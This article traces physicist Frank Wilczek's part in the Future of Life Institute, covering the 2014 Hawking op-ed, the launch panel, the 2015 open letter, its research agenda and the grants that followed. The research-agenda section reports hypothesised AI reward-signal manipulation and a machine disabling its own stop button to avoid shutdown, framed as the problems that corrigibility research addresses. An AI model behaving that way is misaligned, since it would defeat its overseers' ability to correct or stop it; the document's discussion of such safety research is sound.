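# Frank Wilczek and the Future of Life Institute's Scientific Advisory Board

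## What is the Future of Life Institute, and what was Wilczek's place in it?

Frank Wilczek (born 1951) is an American theoretical physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), not an AI researcher. He shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work he did in 1973, as a graduate student at Princeton, with his supervisor David Gross. David Politzer reached the same result independently. They found that the strong force, which binds quarks together inside protons and neutrons, weakens as quarks get closer to each other, so at very short range they behave almost like free particles. This effect, called asymptotic freedom, was important in developing quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. Wilczek later named the axion, a hypothetical particle that might make up some of the universe's dark matter, and worked on anyons, particle-like excitations that occur only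 in two dimensions.

He was nonetheless an early member of the Scientific Advisory Board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chiefly AI. It is harder to establish how much his membership involved.

### The institute and its mission

Five people founded FLI in March 2014. Max Tegmark was a cosmologist at MIT, Anthony Aguirre a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Jaan Tallinn a founding engineer of Skype. Viktoriya Krakovna was a graduate student at Harvard, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, was a graduate student at Boston University. Volunteers ran the organisation, mostly through brainstorming meetings in the Boston area. Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, provided the seed money. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a digest of the organisation's tax filings, lists income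 of $201,329 and spending of $22,410 for 2014.

FLI's broad founding mission was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future, in which humanity would steer its own course through new technologies. The mission did not mention AI, though AI was the founders' main concern from early on, ahead of biotechnology and nuclear weapons. *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, which Tallinn also helped to found, quoted the mission a week after FLI's public launch. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 repeat it almost unchanged, followed by a sentence about grants for research on keeping AI beneficial.

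FLI's publications on AI often use the terms "existential risk" and "superintelligence". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. A war or pandemic that killed millions but left civilisation able to recover would not meet this definition. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI's founders worry that people might lose control of superintelligent machines and might have no chance to correct the mistake.

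Other organisations were already working on this problem in 2014, including CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. When asked that year how FLI differed, Krakovna said it would do less research than the two English centres and more outreach, for which it had volunteers and good academic connections. Famous scientists were obviously useful to an outreach group with a budget of at most a few thousand dollars a month.

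### Directors and advisers

The directors of a nonprofit govern it by approving its budget and appointing its executives, and they are legally accountable for it. Members of an advisory board lend their judgement, contacts and reputation, but they have none of these powers or duties, and the directors are free to disregard their advice.

Tegmark was a founder of FLI, its president and one of its directors. Wilczek was an adviser, as was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. These roles are easy to confuse because all three men signed the same newspaper article with Stephen Hawking in April 2014, a month after FLI was founded.

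The tax filings are good evidence that Wilczek never governed FLI. An American nonprofit has to name its directors in its annual return whether or not it pays them, and the returns that ProPublica collected for 2014 to 2024 name no board member from outside the group of five founders. Neither Wilczek nor Russell appears in any year. The returns are not evidence about Wilczek's work as an adviser, since they don't have to list unpaid outside advisers. In its audited accounts for 2025, FLI places its unrestricted funds at the discretion of its management and board of directors and does not mention advisers.

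No known charter, annual report or grant document sets out what FLI's advisers were supposed to do. The closest thing to a description is a remark Krakovna made in mid-2014, when she introduced the new organisation to an online community interested in existential risk. She wrote that the board was not only for prestige, and that its local members came to FLI's meetings while some of the others joined in projects from a distance.

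Krakovna's remark deserves some weight because she was running the volunteers and would have known who turned up. But she was also appealing for donations and help, so she had reason to present the board as active. Wilczek worked at MIT and so would count as local, but Krakovna did not say which local members attended or how often, and no minutes or attendance list has surfaced. Her remark makes it more likely that Wilczek went to some early meetings, but does not establish that he did.

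Nothing on record shows that Wilczek reviewed proposals for FLI's first grants programme, though some members of the Scientific Advisory Board may have done so. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced 37 winning research teams after an "expert review" of almost 300 proposals. Open Philanthropy, which put $1,186,000 into the programme, described Daniel Dewey, an AI risk researcher it later hired, as highly involved in helping FLI administer it. Neither statement links the board to the review or the administration.

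### Who sat on the board

The fullest surviving descriptions of the board are in old versions of Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute*. A version from about 2018 gives the board 14 members as of 2017, 13 men and one woman, and names Russell, Wilczek, Hawking, the biologist George Church, the cosmologist Saul Perlmutter, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. The March 2022 version still gave 14 members, and also named the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and the astrophysicist Sandra Faber. Rossi and Faber are both women, so either the membership had changed since 2017 or one of the counts was wrong. Volunteer editors compiled both lists, and neither is complete.

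Of the ten board members listed in 2022, including Hawking, who had died in 2018, four were physicists or astronomers and two were computer scientists. The board was not limited to scientists. When a reader asked in 2014 why Freeman was on a scientific board, Krakovna replied that he was an experienced science communicator who could advise on outreach. Wilczek was not an odd choice for this group of prominent people, since physics was well represented and AI specialists were a minority of the known members.

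By Krakovna's account, Tegmark assembled the board, and he drew on a fairly close circle. He and Wilczek both belong to the MIT Center for Theoretical Physics. In 2005, Tegmark and Aguirre had founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which gives grants for research on basic problems in physics and cosmology. Wilczek is a member. By 2006 that institute had a scientific advisory board of its own, so two of FLI's founders had used the arrangement before. The two institutes also ran an essay contest together, and Galef (2014) reported the winners in *November 2014 Newsletter*.

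Wilczek does not seem to have published an account of why he joined, and nobody else has left one. A colleague down the corridor may well have asked him, but this is undocumented. Krakovna did explain how FLI came to recruit Alda and Freeman, who in her words cared about science and the future and whom Tegmark already knew.

Wilczek looks more like a newcomer among the people already committed to work on existential risk. Moss (2014) noted in a short item for Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all on CSER's advisory board by May 2014. Church was also a CSER adviser. Moss mentioned no such affiliation for Wilczek and introduced him simply as a Nobel laureate. He was apparently the only one of the April article's four authors without a formal tie to CSER.

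### When he was a member

No source says when Wilczek joined. The earliest trace of his membership is an undated comment in an online discussion of the April 2014 article. The commenter wrote that all four signatories came from the scientific advisory board of a brand-new organisation founded by Tegmark and four others. Another participant mentioned that the organisation had only a placeholder website, which fits a date in the first weeks after the founding. The comment is weak evidence because it is anonymous and counts Tegmark as an adviser, when he was a founder and the president.

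FLI's own early material gives little evidence of whether Wilczek was an adviser. Tegmark's *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014) has a line or two of biography for each participant in the public launch at MIT on 24 May 2014, where Wilczek spoke. Wilczek's entry gives his professorship and his Nobel Prize but no role at FLI. This is weak evidence that he had no role, because Church's entry doesn't mention one either, and Krakovna named Church as an adviser at about the same time. In January 2015, The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) placed Hawking, Musk and Freeman on the advisory board and mentioned Wilczek only as a signatory of FLI's first open letter. That omission is also weak evidence, because a reporter writing for general readers had no need to name more than three board members.

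The earliest dated statement that names Wilczek as an adviser is in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which describes the board as of 2017. The article cites FLI's "Who we are" page, which an editor consulted on 11 June 2014. If Wilczek's name was on that page then, he was on the board within three months of the founding. But editors add names to a sentence without updating its reference, so the citation doesn't prove that he was. Together, the citation and the forum comment make it probable that he was a member from the spring of 2014, though the evidence that he was one by 2017 is much stronger.

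His later status is less clear. The March 2022 version of Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute* includes him, citing the same FLI page, which an editor had accessed on 13 April 2020. By May 2023 the article no longer mentioned a 14-person Scientific Advisory Board, only the institute's "advisors", with Wilczek still among them. The new wording could reflect a change at FLI or just an editor shortening the sentence.

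FLI evidently still mentioned outside advisers when describing itself after it had become a professional organisation. *Future of Life (FLI)*, an undated entry on the job site politjobs, reproduces a text that says the institute consists of its board, staff and external advisers and has more than 20 full-time employees. The text is unlikely to be older than 2022, because FLI reported no salaries until 2021, when its entire wage bill, including executives, was less than $200,000.

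The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later took down its list of advisers, though the date is unknown. In November 2026, its *Our people* page listed a board of directors, still the same five founders, and about forty staff. The page linked to another thanking past volunteers, but listed no past or present advisers. No announcement that FLI had dissolved the advisory board has turned up.

The change affected everyone on the list, including Russell and Church, so it isn't evidence that Wilczek resigned, or that he still advises FLI informally. His profile page, Future of Life Institute's *Frank Wilczek*, was still on the organisation's website in November 2025, but it gives his position as professor of physics at MIT, with no advisory title or dates. Its opening description repeats word for word the biography that Tegmark posted for the 2014 launch event, which suggests that the text is left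 over from then and doesn't reflect a current appointment. Online biographies still call Wilczek a member of the Scientific Advisory Board, although FLI no longer lists such a board.

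## What did Wilczek say in public when the institute began?

In FLI's first three months, Wilczek's only public contributions were an opinion article signed with Tegmark, Russell and Hawking and a panel discussion with four other speakers. Because he shared both with others, neither clearly shows what he personally thought. No piece about AI that he wrote alone that spring has been found.

### How the article came about

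Tegmark (2017) gives the fullest account in *Life 3.0*, his popular book on the future of AI. FLI held its first meeting at Tegmark's house on 15 March 2014, where about thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area brainstormed about what to do. They broadly agreed that the first major goal should be to make AI-safety research mainstream. According to Tegmark, Wilczek proposed writing an op-ed first, so that more people would notice the problem and find it harder to dismiss. Tegmark includes this in his story of the meeting, which implies that Wilczek attended, though he doesn't say so explicitly.

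Tegmark then recruited Hawking and Russell. He didn't meet Russell until June, in a Paris café, after the article was out. The piece went through many edits, and The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned it down, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington, the site's co-founder, put it at the top of the front page.

Nobody else has confirmed Tegmark's account, written three years later, that the idea was Wilczek's. But he had no obvious reason to give the credit away, and others at the time credited Tegmark himself. *Cosmic Quest*, a 2014 interview with Tegmark in The Humanist, introduced him as the man who had "rallied" Hawking and other luminaries. Both accounts could be true, since Wilczek could have had the idea and Tegmark done the recruiting.

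The article appeared in April 2014 as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines". Its title and opening sentence refer to *Transcendence*, a film that opened that weekend, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind lives on in a computer. The cast also included Morgan Freeman, who was an FLI adviser by the middle of the year. The Independent, a British newspaper, ran a lightly edited version on 1 May as *Stephen Hawking*. A blog reposted the April article later in May as HuffPost's *Beware of Super Machines* (2014).

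### The argument

The four authors began with recent advances, including self-driving cars, a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and digital assistants such as Siri. They expected the coming decades to bring far more. They reasoned that because human intelligence had produced everything civilisation has to offer, nobody could predict what people might achieve with machines to magnify it, though most would hope for an end to war, disease and poverty. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

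They sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. In the near term, armies were considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation, a point they took from *The Second Machine Age*, a book by the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Neither concern depends on superintelligence. Russell had discussed the weapons with the charity evaluator GiveWell two months earlier. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he thought fully autonomous weapons required only combining a few existing technologies.

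The argument about the more distant future starts from physics. A brain is an arrangement of particles, and no physical law prevents other arrangements from performing more advanced computations. This is hard to dispute if intelligence is a kind of computation, as the authors assumed. But they also wrote that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", which is a much larger claim that doesn't follow. Physics can allow machines better than brains and still limit what those machines can do. Tegmark himself wrote in *Life 3.0* that the laws of physics set the ultimate limits of life in the cosmos.

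The op-ed then turned to self-improvement. The mathematician Irving Good had pointed out in 1965 that a machine with superhuman intelligence could design a better machine, and that machine a better one still. Whether this leads to an explosion in ability depends on how much each redesign adds. If every redesign made a machine 10 per cent more capable, fifty of them would multiply its ability by about 117. If the first added 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, and so on, halving each time, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. The op-ed gives no argument that returns would be steady rather than diminishing, but it claims only that an explosive transition is "possible".

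AI researchers had already raised doubts of this kind. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, described an earlier meeting at Asilomar in California, where most participants were sceptical of an intelligence explosion but couldn't rule it out. They were unsure whether software could rewrite itself without breaking down, or whether a machine could avoid having to learn slowly from experience.

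Hawking and his co-authors imagined superhuman machines outsmarting financial markets, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people could not understand. The article is best remembered for saying next that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". An army with autonomous weapons is dangerous because of what its commanders might order, but a superintelligent machine might be dangerous whoever owned it, because its owners might be unable to correct or stop it.

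But great ability alone doesn't make a machine uncontrollable. If a brilliant machine reliably did what people wanted, it would be under control, and who gave the orders would matter more than ever. The argument works only if such reliability is hard to achieve, and the op-ed gives no reason to believe that it is. Russell had given GiveWell a reason, which is that nobody knows how to write down a formula for good outcomes that a machine could safely maximise. Training the machine with rewards doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone still has to specify when it earns a reward.

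### From possible to worth preparing for

In the most quoted passage, the authors asked whether people would simply reply "OK, call us when you get here" if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They thought people were responding to AI in more or less this way.

The comparison is vivid, but it assumes what sceptics dispute. The aliens have announced that they are coming and roughly when. Physics doesn't establish either of these things about AI, which could be physically possible and still be a thousand years away. The comparison is also too gloomy in one respect, because people can choose what kind of machines to build, a choice they wouldn't have with approaching aliens.

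To get from "possible" to "worth preparing for", one needs estimates of several quantities. Let *p* be the chance that superhuman AI arrives within the period in question, *h* the chance that it then causes a disaster if nobody has prepared, *r* the share of that danger that early research would remove, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the research. Preparing is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

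If *p*, *h* and *r* are each 10 per cent, the left-hand side is a thousandth of *L*. When *L* is the loss of humanity's whole future, a thousandth of it would justify a large research programme. But if research done now would be useless, *r* is zero and no loss is large enough to justify the cost. The argument from physics shows only that no law of nature makes *p* zero.

Tegmark filled part of this gap elsewhere. In an earlier essay, Edge's *Life As We Know It*, he proposed that even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within our lifetime would justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP on the issue. Matching the two percentages is arbitrary, because the right sum also depends on *h*, *r* and *L*. His later comparison with home insurance, in *Life 3.0*, is more careful, since a non-negligible risk of fire is enough to justify a modest premium. But unlike insurance, which pays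 out after a fire, safety research has to prevent the disaster, so its value still depends on whether early work can succeed.

The sceptics disputed *p* and *r*, not the physics. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away". The AI researcher Oren Etzioni accepted that the field would one day face deep philosophical questions, but thought the problem was too remote to think about productively. David McAllester, who had led the panel on long-term questions at Asilomar, was less confident about the timing and was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

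Russell answered the sceptics with a story about nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard, irritated by the remark, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is near, but it is one hand-picked case, and people have also promised many technologies that never came. A case from AI is better evidence. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years of basic research before they could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system didn't understand what it saw, but he had been wrong about when machines would be able to do the task. His mistake makes it harder to justify waiting because an expert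 forecasts a long delay, though it doesn't establish a date for superintelligence.

### The complaint about neglect, and the authors' ties

The article ended with a complaint that little serious research was going on outside small non-profit institutes, and named CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and FLI. Russell had told GiveWell much the same in February. He said that the main professional association for AI had convened a panel on risks a few years before, and that the panel had concluded mainly that the technology was too far off to be of present concern. The US Air Force had begun a programme on testing autonomous systems, but he expected it to focus on the next generation of military hardware. He thought the field's biggest obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, and suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two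 together to start one.

FLI was an odd inclusion in the list. It was about five weeks old, had done no research and planned to focus on outreach. Neither version mentioned that the authors had ties to institutes they were recommending. The biographical notes give Tegmark's professorship and latest book but omit that he was FLI's president. Wilczek's note gives his professorship and Nobel Prize. The notes also omit the other three authors' ties to CSER, which Moss mentioned within a week of the British version. The lapse was modest, since the authors didn't ask for money and the ties were not secret, but they were telling the public whom to take seriously and should have disclosed the ties.

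The complaint is now out of date. In 2017, Tegmark wrote that many groups around the world were pursuing AI-safety research. FLI grew from a volunteer group to about forty staff in 2026, but this is a poor measure of research because much of its work is advocacy. No count comparing the whole field in 2014 and 2026 has turned up.

### Whose words they were

Tegmark's essay for Edge also helps to show who drafted the op-ed. It already contains the sentence about physical law and particles, the references to Good and to Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the term "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, and the description of machines that outsmart markets and manipulate leaders. Tegmark also called people "curiously complacent", which anticipates the op-ed's title. The wording of the physics was Tegmark's, though readers might have attributed it to Wilczek, the Nobel laureate.

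The op-ed is more cautious than the essay in one place. Tegmark had thought it "quite clear" that the effects of superhuman AI would be explosive, but the op-ed says only that they might be. A co-author may have asked for the change, or Tegmark may have reconsidered. The op-ed's passages on weapons and jobs are more likely to have come from a co-author, because the essay has nothing comparable. Russell is the more likely source of the weapons passage, given his conversation with GiveWell, but it could also be Wilczek, who took up the same subject a month later.

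### The launch panel

FLI launched publicly on the evening of Saturday 24 May 2014, in a lecture hall at MIT. Alan Alda moderated a discussion called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". Tegmark listed a topic for each speaker: synthetic biology for George Church, personal genetics for the Harvard geneticist Ting Wu, the economics of automation for McAfee, near-term AI and autonomous weapons for Wilczek, and long-term AI and the singularity for Tallinn.

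The three speakers on AI thus divided the subject much as the op-ed had. Wilczek had the near-term part, although the op-ed he signed was about superintelligence. Tegmark promised a video and a transcript when he announced the event. No copy of the transcript has turned up, and the written notices of the event don't quote Wilczek. CSER reported only that the panel covered genetics, AI and how scientists can advocate for safe technological progress, so Wilczek's opinions on his topic aren't known.

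A notice of the event helps date his membership. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that FLI "will host" the evening with "board members" Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek. The future tense places the notice before 24 May. It uses "board members" for both directors, who included Tallinn, and advisers, but for Wilczek "board" can only mean the Scientific Advisory Board. The notice is stronger evidence that he belonged to it in the spring of 2014 than the forum comment or the Wikipedia citation.

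### Reception and the question of expertise

Tegmark believed that the article set off a wave of media coverage of AI safety that lasted for the rest of 2014. It did get attention, but he was judging his own campaign, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and public warnings from Elon Musk and Bill Gates came in the same months. Wilczek's fame added little to the attention, and much of the early coverage treated the article as Hawking's. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* welcomed it and mentioned the other three authors in the text. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* attributed the naming of the four institutes to Hawking alone. The blogger Wei credited all four authors in *We should take Skynet seriously*, but the headline referred to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

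People who already worried about AI were pleased with the piece, though some criticized it. In one online discussion, a reader complained that it contained hardly any argument and would have persuaded nobody new. Another replied that it was an argument from authority, and that six paragraphs for a general audience could hardly be anything else.

The authors' authority therefore matters, and three of the four were physicists. Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor and the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, objected that Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, who both called AI an existential threat, "don't work in AI themselves". He was speaking in an interview that a Tesla owners' forum reproduced in the thread *FSD very far away due to regulations?*. He said people in the field know how hard it is to make anything work as a product. He also thought outsiders overestimate the competence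 of a machine that performs one task well because they judge it as they would a person. Brooks was not discussing the op-ed and didn't mention Wilczek, but his objection applies equally to Wilczek. Even Bostrom, who shared the authors' concern, complained to The New Yorker about the sort of retired physicist who writes a popular book and pontificates.

Part of the argument is physics, and physicists are competent to say that nature permits machines better than brains, but the sceptics rarely denied this. Brooks told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was 100 per cent sure human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. That is a forecast about engineering, and Wilczek's Nobel Prize for work on quarks gives him no special authority on it.

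Russell's signature is a better reply. He had co-written the field's standard textbook and had described his concerns to GiveWell two weeks before FLI's first meeting, so he was not simply endorsing the physicists' opinions. A participant in the online discussion who had met him as a student put little weight on the physicists but was startled that Russell had signed. Russell alone could not settle the question, and by his own account most of his colleagues had shown little interest in it. But he knew the engineering, and he thought the case for waiting had weakened over the previous five to ten years.

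## What did the institute ask for in January 2015, and did Wilczek take part?

In January 2015, nine months after the op-ed said that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks of AI, FLI published an open letter calling for more such research, and Wilczek signed it. He almost certainly missed the conference where FLI circulated the letter, and nothing connects him with the research agenda attached to it or with the grants that followed.

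### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the attendance as 79. Eleven people planned the scientific programme, including Tegmark, Russell and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Two others, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Francesca Rossi, were FLI advisers. Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Rossi had joined the Scientific Advisory Board.

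The programme, still online in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had sessions on the economy, how and when people might build human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. To encourage frank discussion, FLI kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Many speakers later posted their slides, but there is no public record of what participants said about the letter.

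According to a note on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, the letter circulated at the conference. Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, that "essentially everyone" there had signed by the end. Galef (2015) announced the letter publicly in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January. The same day, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories. The number had passed 8,600 by the end of the year and is now 11,251.

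The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates its current page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the letter came out. FLI relaunched its website that October and put the same date on a press release from 1 July, so 28 October is probably when someone copied the old pages to the new site.

### A mild request

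The letter's signatories observed that AI had begun to move from the laboratory into commercial use, and that even small improvements were now worth enough money to attract more investment, which led to further improvements. They thought the benefits could include an end to disease and poverty. They therefore recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

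The institute didn't ask anyone to stop, slow down or regulate anything. The letter doesn't contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and its only hint of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls". Gizmodo still covered it as a warning.

The request was so modest that the heads of AI research at Facebook and Google could support it without giving anything up. So could Oren Etzioni, who considered the long-term problem too remote to think about productively, and Tomaso Poggio, who had just predicted decades of slow progress. This breadth of support helped FLI by making it harder to dismiss safety research as the hobby of a few worried outsiders, but it also means we can infer little from a signature about what the signatory believed. Wilczek committed himself to much more in the op-ed, where he and his co-authors wrote that AI might be the last big event in human history.

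The letter was meant to build agreement. Once the founders had it, they returned to their main worry more openly in the call for grant proposals that FLI issued later that month. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) repeats the op-ed's line about the last event almost word for word. It also gives priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities".

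### The research agenda

The detailed requests are in the research priorities document, which FLI attached to the letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists examples of useful research, divided into short-term and long-term topics. Two FLI volunteers, Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, contributed heavily to the first draft.

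The short-term topics begin with economics. They include forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and studies of policies such as retraining and a basic income. The paper notes that unemployment, unlike leisure, often brings unhappiness and isolation, and proposes studying what allows people who don't need to work to flourish. It also suggests that GDP per head might be a poor measure of welfare in a heavily automated economy.

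In law and ethics, they asked who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they wrote, the manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The families of those who died would know whom to sue, but the people saved would never realize that the cars had saved them. They also asked about privacy and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be defined precisely enough to enforce.

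### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell and colleagues divided the computer science section, on making systems behave as intended, into four problems. A self-driving car can illustrate all four.

**Verification** means proving that a system satisfies certain formal properties, or in the authors' words, "Did I build the system right?" The proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Suppose engineers want to prove that a car will never hit a stationary obstacle. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*, the car needs a stopping distance of

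*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, *d* is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If the sensors detect every obstacle at 50 metres, the car always stops in time. The assumptions φ cover the brakes and sensors, and the requirement ψ is that there are no collisions.

Programmers had already proved similar theorems about ordinary software, including seL4, a complete operating-system kernel. Such proofs are harder for systems that learn. If the car recognises obstacles with a trained neural network, engineers cannot prove that it will recognise every one, so they have to rely on statistics. To be 95 per cent confident that the network misses fewer than one obstacle in a million, they would need about three million independent tests without a single miss. Even then, the result would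 hold only for conditions like those in the tests. Russell and colleagues noted that guarantees for learning systems usually require impractically large samples.

**Validity**, or "Did I build the right system?", means ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do things that nobody wants. It can fail because φ is false or because ψ is a bad requirement. On ice, for example, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, making the stopping distance 110 metres, more than twice the range of the sensors. φ would then be false, and the car would crash even though the proof contained no error. As for ψ, a car that never leaves the garage would meet a requirement never to hit anything. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can do best by dumping its dirt on the floor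 and cleaning it up again. No proof can rule out a bad requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

Training a machine with rewards can go wrong in a similar way, because the reward only stands in for what people want. Russell and colleagues thought very capable systems would probably try to manipulate their reward signals or control them directly.

**Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. An attacker might break into the car's software, or feed its sensors a false picture of an empty road. Verification helps by removing bugs that attackers could exploit, but the proof about stopping distances assumed that the sensor readings were genuine.

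**Control** means that people can still intervene after the system has started to operate: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" In an emergency, a self-driving car has to brake by itself. If a driver who has been reading needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, the car travels 100 metres in that time, twice as far as its sensors can see. People can take control only when there is more time, for instance well before a difficult junction. Russell and colleagues considered automated vehicles a good test-bed for such handovers.

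The long-term part of the agenda applies the same four headings to much more capable machines. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from proving in the obvious way that an equally powerful successor is reliable. Validity becomes the problem of giving a machine human values that nobody can write down in full, perhaps by having it infer them from people's behaviour. Security includes building "containers" for systems that might be dangerous outside them. The control problem is that a machine choosing the best way to complete a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't complete the task afterwards. For example, a car whose only goal was to arrive on time would, if it were clever enough, have a reason to disable its own stop button. The agenda includes research on "corrigible" systems, which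 would not resist correction.

They did not claim that such machines were close, and they acknowledged other researchers' doubts about an intelligence explosion. They argued only that the chance of success was not negligible. Most of the short-term agenda would be worth pursuing even if that chance were zero, which helps explain why sceptics could endorse it.

### Musk's donation and the first grants

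Elon Musk announced at the end of the conference that he would give FLI $10 million for research of this kind, according to Conn. CSER (2015) published the news on 15 January. In FLI's press release about the grants, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) credited the letter with persuading Musk and quoted him as saying that he agreed with all these leading AI researchers. The letter probably did help persuade him, but he was already an FLI adviser and had spoken in the conference session on the intelligence explosion, so he needed less persuading than the press release implies.

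FLI set aside about $6 million for the first round, and about 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total. The four technical problems were the suggested topics in computer science. Open Philanthropy added its $1.2 million because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and because FLI had to spread Musk's money evenly over three years, which made shorter projects hard to fund.

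FLI has published different totals for the 37 winners' grants. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, while its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. FLI described these amounts as recommendations, so later budget changes may explain some of the difference. The $11 million in the headline of FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* apparently combines Musk's whole donation with Open Philanthropy's.

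Many of the projects closely match the agenda. Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 for verification work, attaching formal proofs to software that reasons about probabilities. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to make systems notice when they meet something their designers had not anticipated, which in the terms used above means that φ is no longer true. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, received $50,000 for a method of control in which a machine predicts what a human overseer would have done and does the same.

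A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy had mixed feelings about them. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers were applying the label "safety research" to work they would have done anyway. It also credited the letter with one unplanned effect. Partly because of the letter, an official at the National Science Foundation, an American government agency that funds research, contacted Russell, who argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

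At least three of the grants went to FLI's own advisers. Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research centre, the largest award. Russell received $342,727, the largest award for a single project, and Rossi received $275,000. Together they received almost a third of the money, most of which came from another adviser. All three were obvious candidates in a very small field, and Open Philanthropy, which attended the final panel meeting, was pleased with the decisions, so the awards don't show favouritism. But the call for proposals contains no rule about applications from FLI's advisers, and FLI should have published one.

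### Wilczek's signature

Wilczek is easy to miss among the signatories because FLI's current page shows fewer than ninety names before a "Read More" button, and his is not one of them. The names shown include Russell, Rossi, Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, Brynjolfsson, George Church and the astronomer Martin Rees, all fellow advisers of Wilczek's.

The magazine of the main professional association for AI reprinted the letter in its Winter 2015 issue, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a longer list of the earliest signatories. The list includes Wilczek, described as "Nobel Laureate for his work on the strong nuclear force", between Aguirre and the MIT physicist Marin Soljačić. This is good evidence that he signed, and did so early.

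The exact date is less certain, and Wilczek may have signed before the letter was published or in the first few days after. The magazine's editor wrote that the names appear in the order people signed. Tegmark is two places below Wilczek, and CSER counted Tegmark among the signatories on 11 January, so Wilczek should have signed by then too. But Wilczek is in roughly hundredth place, and CSER's figure that day was only "over 70". The list also looks partly arranged by hand, with colleagues from the same institute next to each other and the letter's organisers far down.

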